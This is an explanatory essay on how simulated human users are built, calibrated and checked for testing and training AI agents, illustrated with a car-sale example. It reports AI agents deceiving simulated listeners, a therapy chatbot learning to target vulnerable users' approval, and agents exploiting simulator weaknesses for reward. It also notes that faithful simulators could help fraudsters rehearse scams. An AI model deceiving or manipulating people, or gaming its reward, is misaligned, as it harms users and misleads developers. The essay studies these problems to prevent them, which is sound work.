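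The study measured deception by how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. This matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures tested. Language models with apparently harmless goals deceived the listener in about 26% of their turns. Training with a reward that penalised deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

A trusting listener led to more honest behaviour because the reward depended on whether the listener's beliefs were accurate. Its credulity may even have helped, because each false statement it accepts makes its beliefs less accurate and lowers the score, while a sceptical listener might ignore the lie and leave the score unchanged. But a listener that accepts everything would be useless for finding out how often real people fall for the lie.

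A more faithful simulation therefore gives a developer a better estimate of what works on people, but the reward has to set the agent's aim. In the car sale, the developer could check the agent's statements against the service record and penalise every false one, whether or not the buyer believes it. The agent would then have a reason to be honest with both the credulous simulated buyer and the realistic one. A faithful buyer would still help the developer learn which true statements persuade people and which confuse them.

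More faithful simulations of people are also useful to manipulators. Moore and colleagues describe their measurements of how beliefs change during a conversation as a stronger basis for "safer optimization of persuasive systems". Since the apparent ranking of persuaders changes with the target, an accurate simulated persuadee would help anyone choosing a sales pitch, including a fraudster. The fraudster could rehearse a scam thousands of times without a victim who might report it. This risk is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether practice on a more faithful persuadee improves manipulation of real people.

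This problem is most acute when the simulated people are vulnerable. Stress tests need such people, but an agent that also trains on their approval may learn to target them, as the chatbot in the therapy setting did. A developer could test the agent with them and score it on what happens to them, without ever rewarding it for their approval.

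## Can simulators be calibrated to human behaviour?

Calibrating a simulator means adjusting it to fit data on human behaviour. Developers can make a simulator more like people in the respects they target, but it often becomes less like them in others. Training on real messages does the most to make a simulator write like a person, yet the resulting models still play τ-bench customers poorly. There is very little evidence from real people that any method works for simulating bargaining opponents or people being persuaded.

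The methods need very different amounts of human data:

| Method | Human data needed | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on how to behave | None | Yes, on τ-bench |
| Profiles of real users | Earlier messages from each user | A model compared the simulations with real transcripts |
| Rules for revealing secrets | None for the rules themselves | Partial |
| Rules for resisting persuasion | None | None |
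| Training on people's messages | Many thousands of conversations | Yes |
| Training for a consistent persona | None | People rated consistency, not realism |
| Correcting the final result | A small sample of tasks done with both real and simulated people | Part of the method |

### Describing people in the prompt

The easiest fix is to tell the simulator how real people differ from it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 τ-bench tasks. They gave it a new prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

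| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that contain a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
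| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration.

The score for reactions to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which accounts for well over half of the drop in the index. Part of that fall is less serious than it looks, because a drop from 1.3% to 0.7% in emotional turns, about one turn in 170, cuts the Dice score for that feature from 100 to 70. The higher outcome error is more worrying because the agent's results with the simulator became a worse guide to its results with people. With only 50 tasks, some of this could be luck, and Zhou and colleagues say that their small experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt.

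A better prompt may be hard to find, because models differ in how strongly they react to the same instruction. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, studied the instructions about mood and manner already in τ-bench's tasks, like the one that makes Mei Davis sad and brief. When a task described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. With these instructions, the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages rose from 514 to 1,218 characters, and its use of frustrated language rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. The same model became less emotional under Zhou and colleagues' prompt.

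Removing the directions raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks with all six simulators, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average. On airline tasks, it stayed at about 48%. Zhu and colleagues think the directions made the retail tasks artificially hard. That is plausible when a simulated customer writes "*sobs*", but no people played these tasks, so the experiment can't show which success rate is closer to the one the agent would have with human customers.

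### Copying the habits of real users

A developer can also base the simulator's instructions on real users' conversations. Zhu and colleagues started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and kept 21,637 English conversations with GPT-4o that had at least three substantive turns. GPT-4o then read each user's messages and wrote up to 15 instructions for imitating that person, with examples in the person's own words. One profile includes an instruction to hesitate with "hmm" or "ahh" and the example "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show the simulator how far to take a habit, which it might exaggerate if given only the instruction. The 7,275 profiles also include details such as age or education, which the user had mentioned or a model had guessed.

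To test the profiles, GPT-4o replayed 600 conversations, once with only the user's goal and once with the profile as well. GPT-4o also judged whether each replay matched the original in five respects. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. The rate without profiles was that high only because technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. In the other four respects (personality, wording, sharing of information and pacing), the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. Wording remained the hardest to match, at 26.2% with profiles.

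This is a large gain, although about two thirds of those comparisons still failed. It's unclear how high the score could go, because the study didn't compare two real conversations by the same person.

A bigger problem is that most profiles drew partly on the same conversation used to test the simulator. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from that conversation but kept the instructions GPT-4o had based on it. Only 70 of the 600 cases used a profile built entirely from other conversations. For the rest, the test partly measures whether a simulator can follow a description of a conversation rather than predict how the person would behave in a new one. The profiles in SimulatorArena have a similar weakness.

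Profiles also describe a user's average behaviour, which may differ from how the user behaves on a particular occasion. In conversations about technology, profiles lowered the match on technical knowledge from 99% to 89%, because simulators told to use technical terms sounded too expert.

Zhu and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to the six models playing τ-bench customers. Average success was 45.1% on airline tasks and 64.9% on retail tasks, down from 48.3% and 68.4% with customers who had neither a profile nor directions about mood. The effect varied widely between models. With gpt-oss-20b as the customer, success rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on retail tasks.

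A harder customer isn't necessarily a more lifelike one, though the researchers call this a realistic stress test. In one failure, the customer was supposed to cancel two bookings. Given a terse profile, the simulator asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A terse traveller with real bookings would probably still say which two to cancel. The profile changed how the customer wrote and, as a side effect, what the customer asked for.

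### Rules for opening up

Profiles and persona prompts mostly describe how someone talks. A rule can govern how the simulated person responds to the agent's conduct, which matters more for honesty. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to test AI companions, which offer emotional support. Each simulated user has a list of things they might say and shares the more personal ones only if the companion has earned them.

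| Level | What the companion must do | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Facts |
| 1 | Ask a relevant open question, or let the topic continue naturally | Facts |
| 2 | Reflect a feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to advice | Feelings |
| 3 | Keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
| 4 | Respond well once the user has revealed a feeling | Deep vulnerabilities |

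The companion can't skip from a low level to the top. If it judges or lectures the user, the level drops by one and the user becomes guarded about the subject. A bland reply lowers any higher level to 1. At level 4, a bland reply therefore lowers the level by three and a lecture by only one, which seems an odd way for a person to behave. Reaching a level only permits a disclosure, so the user may still keep the matter private.

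Liu and colleagues used these rules to generate training conversations in which the same simulated user met companions that behaved well, badly or inconsistently. A model trained on these conversations had to apply the rules without being told the current level. The researchers tested it by pairing each user with a good companion and a bad one that touched on sore points. The score was the share of users who revealed more than facts to only the good companion, minus the share who did so to only the bad one. A simulator that tells everyone everything scores 0, as does one that never opens up.

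An untrained model scored 0.09 in Chinese and 0.14 in English, and the trained simulator scored 0.53 and 0.68. In a separate comparison in Chinese, a simulator trained only on the generated conversations scored 0.61, and one trained only on real conversations with companions scored 0.08.

One likely reason is that the real companions seldom behaved well. Only 2.28% of the rated conversations had a companion with a good rating, so a model could learn little about what happens when a companion behaves well. Transcripts also don't record what people chose not to say, such as a secret they kept. ConvApparel's fine-tuned simulator did react realistically to a bad assistant it hadn't been trained on, but shoppers express annoyance openly, so it shows up in the transcripts.

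The evidence from people is mixed. In 999 real sessions, users tended to reveal deep material after the companion had earned it, as the rules predict. But the companion's progress through the levels didn't reliably predict how much people revealed. Five members of the project team compared a real user's next message with the simulator's, and mistook the simulator's for the real one 37.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Unlike most simulators, this one was also too terse. Messages of eight Chinese characters or fewer made up 53.5% of its turns and 27.1% of people's.

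In the car sale, the nurse could keep her £6,000 limit secret and consider sharing it only after the seller has answered her questions frankly. Liu and colleagues think their design could work outside companionship, but they have only sketched such uses, not tested them. A real buyer may also hide her price limit for tactical reasons, however much she trusts the seller.

A simpler approach is to make the simulator uncooperative from the start. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer must insist on a refund five times before giving up. This tests whether an agent gives in under pressure. But because the customer insists five times whatever the agent says, an agent in training gains nothing by explaining the policy well. Such scripts are also fragile. When Zhu and colleagues added a hesitant user's profile to this task, the simulator agreed to a cancellation at the first attempt.

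### Rules for changing one's mind

PersuArena, a test environment for persuasion, also sets rules for how the simulated person reacts. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the companion tests, gave each persuadee a hidden reason for resisting. The reason may be a firm belief, a feeling that the proposal threatens their identity, resentment of pressure, or conflicting wishes. In the car sale, one buyer might need evidence about the engine, while another might resist more as soon as the seller pushes for a decision.

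The prompt also contains rules drawn from psychology. Pressure and repetition increase resistance. If the persuader uses a strategy more than twice without progress, the persuadee becomes permanently immune to it. Losing trust has a bigger effect than gaining it. After each message, the persuadee checks, in order, whether the conversation has stalled, whether there is a concrete request, whether the request violates their values, and whether the persuader has resolved their concerns. They can accept, accept on one condition, refuse, keep talking, or end the conversation undecided.

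These rules should keep the persuadee from being swayed by mere repetition, as plainly prompted persuadees can be. However, like the belief-network persuadee, they build in a theory of how people respond. Experiments with people support the psychology, but the researchers themselves chose details such as the limit of two attempts.

Liu and colleagues used no human participants to check their simulation, and they don't claim human-level fidelity. Their simulated persuadees do waver. With every persuader tested, at least 15% of turns made the persuadee less receptive. Real people waver too, but this result doesn't show that the simulated persuadees waver at the same moments or for the same reasons.

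The simulated person's behaviour also depends heavily on which model applies the rules. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader against Qwen3-14B, then tested it on other models playing the same kinds of persuadee. Persuadees played by GPT-5.6 Luna fully accepted the proposal 75% of the time, compared with 52% for Qwen3-14B and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At most one of these rates can be right for people, and the experiment can't show which, if any, is.

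### Training on what people wrote

With fine-tuning, a simulator learns human behaviour from data, so nobody has to describe it. Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8B this way. They took English conversations from WildChat, removed near-duplicates and set some users aside for testing, which left 343,951 conversations for training. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted without giving the details. The researchers then trained a base version of Llama 3 8B to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, from the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to end the conversation by producing a marker after the assistant's last reply.

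| Measure | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words between opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
| Stays in the user's role when asked for the answer | – | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Ends conversations when real users did (F1, out of 100) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |

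(The F1 score falls if the simulator misses real endings or stops too early.) These are much bigger improvements than prompting has produced. They also held up on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, where UserLM-8B's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B. But PRISM also consists of people chatting with AI assistants, so it tests the simulator on new people but not on a new kind of relationship.

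GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant when UserLM-8B played the user. It solved 57.4% of a set of coding and maths problems, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But part of the difference comes from UserLM-8B conveying only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B also added demands, such as a particular name for a function, more often (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users also leave out information and add demands, but nobody measured how often they would on these problems.

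Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that imitating people's words is the wrong aim, since the same person could express the same view in many ways. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to infer what lay behind a person's real response, such as their beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and way of communicating. A judge model compared these inferences, and the full responses Qwen3-8B generated, with what the person wrote, and gave higher rewards for closer matches. The trained model reasons about the person's state before it writes a response.

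On six collections of real responses, from book reviews to business emails, HumanLM scored 16.3% higher on average than the best alternative for each collection. Models trained only to imitate the text did worst: they matched the writer's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. Even HumanLM averaged just 13.2 on a scale that appears to run to 100, so predicting what a particular person will say remains very hard.

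Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and compare their own reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. These comparisons are useful direct evidence from people, but they cover a single reply to a post, and a negotiation depends on how someone reacts over many turns.

### Good chatbot users, poor customers

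In the τ-bench study, the best general-purpose model scored 76.0 on the User-Sim Index, while UserLM-8B scored 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion, a version of HumanLM, scored 46.9. HumanLM-opinion was especially poor at giving out information as people do, scoring 19.5 out of 100. But in Mehri and colleagues' study of WildChat users, HumanLM-opinion almost tied for first on coding, and UserLM-8B came first on writing.

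The main reason is probably that the two tests require different things. A simulated WildChat user needs only a general goal and a believable way of pursuing it, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers, preferences and fallback options, and mention each at the right time. Naous and colleagues deliberately trained UserLM-8B on vague goals so that it would fill in the details itself. This makes its chatbot users varied, but a customer who invents a detail may make the task impossible. HumanLM-opinion, judging by its name, learned from Reddit users' opinions on other people's problems, which is even less like the task of a customer returning a lamp. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation.

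Overlap between training and test data also inflates some of the WildChat results, including UserLM-8B's lead on writing and HumanLM's results on its own WildChat test. Wu and colleagues trained on the first 80% of the turns in each conversation and tested on the rest, so the training data included the start of every test conversation. The tests by Naous and colleagues are cleaner because the test users did not appear in the training data.

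But overlap can't explain all of UserLM-8B's results. The model had probably seen many of the conversations in HumanLM's WildChat test too, yet it scored only 2.47 there, compared with 6.08 for HumanLM and 3.90 for plain Qwen3-8B, which had no training on users. UserLM-8B writes much as WildChat users do in general, which helps its scores on perplexity and variety of wording, but it is poor at predicting what a particular user will say next.

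Fine-tuning can still help, despite the results on τ-bench. Assistants trained with a fine-tuned simulator did better with real writers, and fine-tuning on Diplomacy messages brought models' tactics modestly closer to those of human players. But a developer who wants to simulate a car buyer needs conversations with people who were buying cars, preferably including some who were misled or walked away. There seems to be no public collection of such conversations on the scale of WildChat.

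### Training for consistency

Some researchers have trained simulators without any human transcripts. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop simulated people from drifting from their assigned personas. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, and a simulated student may drop a stated learning style because the teacher finds another one easier. In earlier work, a teacher agent had learned to exploit this inconsistency in simulated students.

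The reward is the share of the simulator's messages that a judge model finds consistent with the persona. Training Llama 3.1 8B with this reward raised the share by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 20.6% when simulating students and 37.6% when simulating patients. The improvement lasted through long conversations.

Consistency is only one part of fidelity, though. People rated whether messages fitted the persona, not whether real patients or students would have written them. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind. If a simulated nurse's persona includes a distrust of car dealers, training on the reward could make her stay suspicious even after the seller has shown her a full service record. She would be more consistent but a worse stand-in for a person being persuaded, because an agent would get no credit for giving her honest evidence.

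### Correcting the result and leaving the simulator alone

A developer who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds with people can keep an imperfect simulator and correct its answer. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. It needs a small sample of paired tasks, which the agent carries out with both real and simulated people:

corrected result = simulated average on all tasks + (human average − simulated average on the paired tasks)

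Suppose the agent succeeds in 78% of a large set of simulated car sales. On a random sample of those sales, it succeeds 76% of the time with simulated buyers and 62% with real ones. The corrected result is 78 + (62 − 76) = 64%. This is two points higher than the 62% measured with real buyers because the simulated results suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the full set (76% against 78%).

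This works on average even if the simulator is bad, provided that the paired tasks are a random sample and the real buyers resemble the agent's future customers. A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier rather than biased. If the simulated set is very large, the variance of the corrected result is about

Var(H − S) / n

where H and S are the human and simulated results on a paired task (1 for success, 0 for failure) and n is the number of paired tasks. With 100 paired sales, the human figure of 62% has a standard error of 4.9 points by itself. If H and S have a correlation of 0.6, the correction reduces the error to 4.1 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, the correction raises it to 5.8, and the developer would have done better to ignore the simulator. A common refinement gives the simulated results less weight when they track the human ones poorly.

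Vaccaro and Curhan recommend combining data in roughly this way in negotiation research. Large experiments between AI negotiators would show how outcomes vary, and smaller ones with people would show where those results don't match human behaviour. Under suitable assumptions, they say, researchers could then draw valid conclusions about people with less human data.

The correction applies only to the average the developer calculated it for. On τ-bench, the simulator erred in opposite directions on the hardest and the moderately difficult tasks, so a single correction would be wrong for both. The developer would also need separate paired samples for speakers of different dialects.

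The correction doesn't fix training either. Reinforcement learning depends on which behaviour earns more, and subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change that. If a lie earns 7 points on average with simulated buyers and an honest answer earns 0, the lie is still 7 points ahead after the subtraction. To correct the gap, the developer would have to know how real buyers respond to the lie and to the honest answer separately. The correction also goes out of date as training changes the agent, especially if the agent learns to exploit weaknesses that only simulated buyers have.

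### How to check a simulator

Developers should use separate human data to fit a simulator and to test it. Zhou and colleagues chose not to train a simulator on the conversations from their own τ-bench study, because that would have spoiled the study as a test. No person or task should appear in both sets of data. If developers fit a simulator to a person's early messages and test it on that person's later ones, as in HumanLM's WildChat data, the result gives little evidence of how well it simulates new people.

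Running the agent with several simulators also helps. If a result appears with only one, it probably reflects that simulator's particular behaviour. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because most models play people in similar ways, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a human check for any claim about real users. People can do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones, so the developer can check whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold. Choosing those tasks at random within each level of difficulty would also allow a separate correction for each level.

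A check on rankings alone can miss a large error. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play the users in their companion tests, all 12 companions scored higher, but none moved more than two places in the ranking. Their own simulator kept both the ranking and the scores stable, with a rank correlation of 0.993. However, the comparison was with an earlier run that used a simulator of the same design, so it shows that the test is repeatable but doesn't establish that real users would rank the companions in that order.

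For the car-selling agent, a reasonable plan is to fit the simulated buyers on one group of real buyers and test them on another, with cheap and expensive cars in both groups. Ordinary sales may contain too few evasions to measure, so some test conversations should involve a seller who dodges questions. A person or a scripted system could play this seller, and the buyers should be told about the setup afterwards. After each major round of training, the developer should try the new agent with real buyers again.
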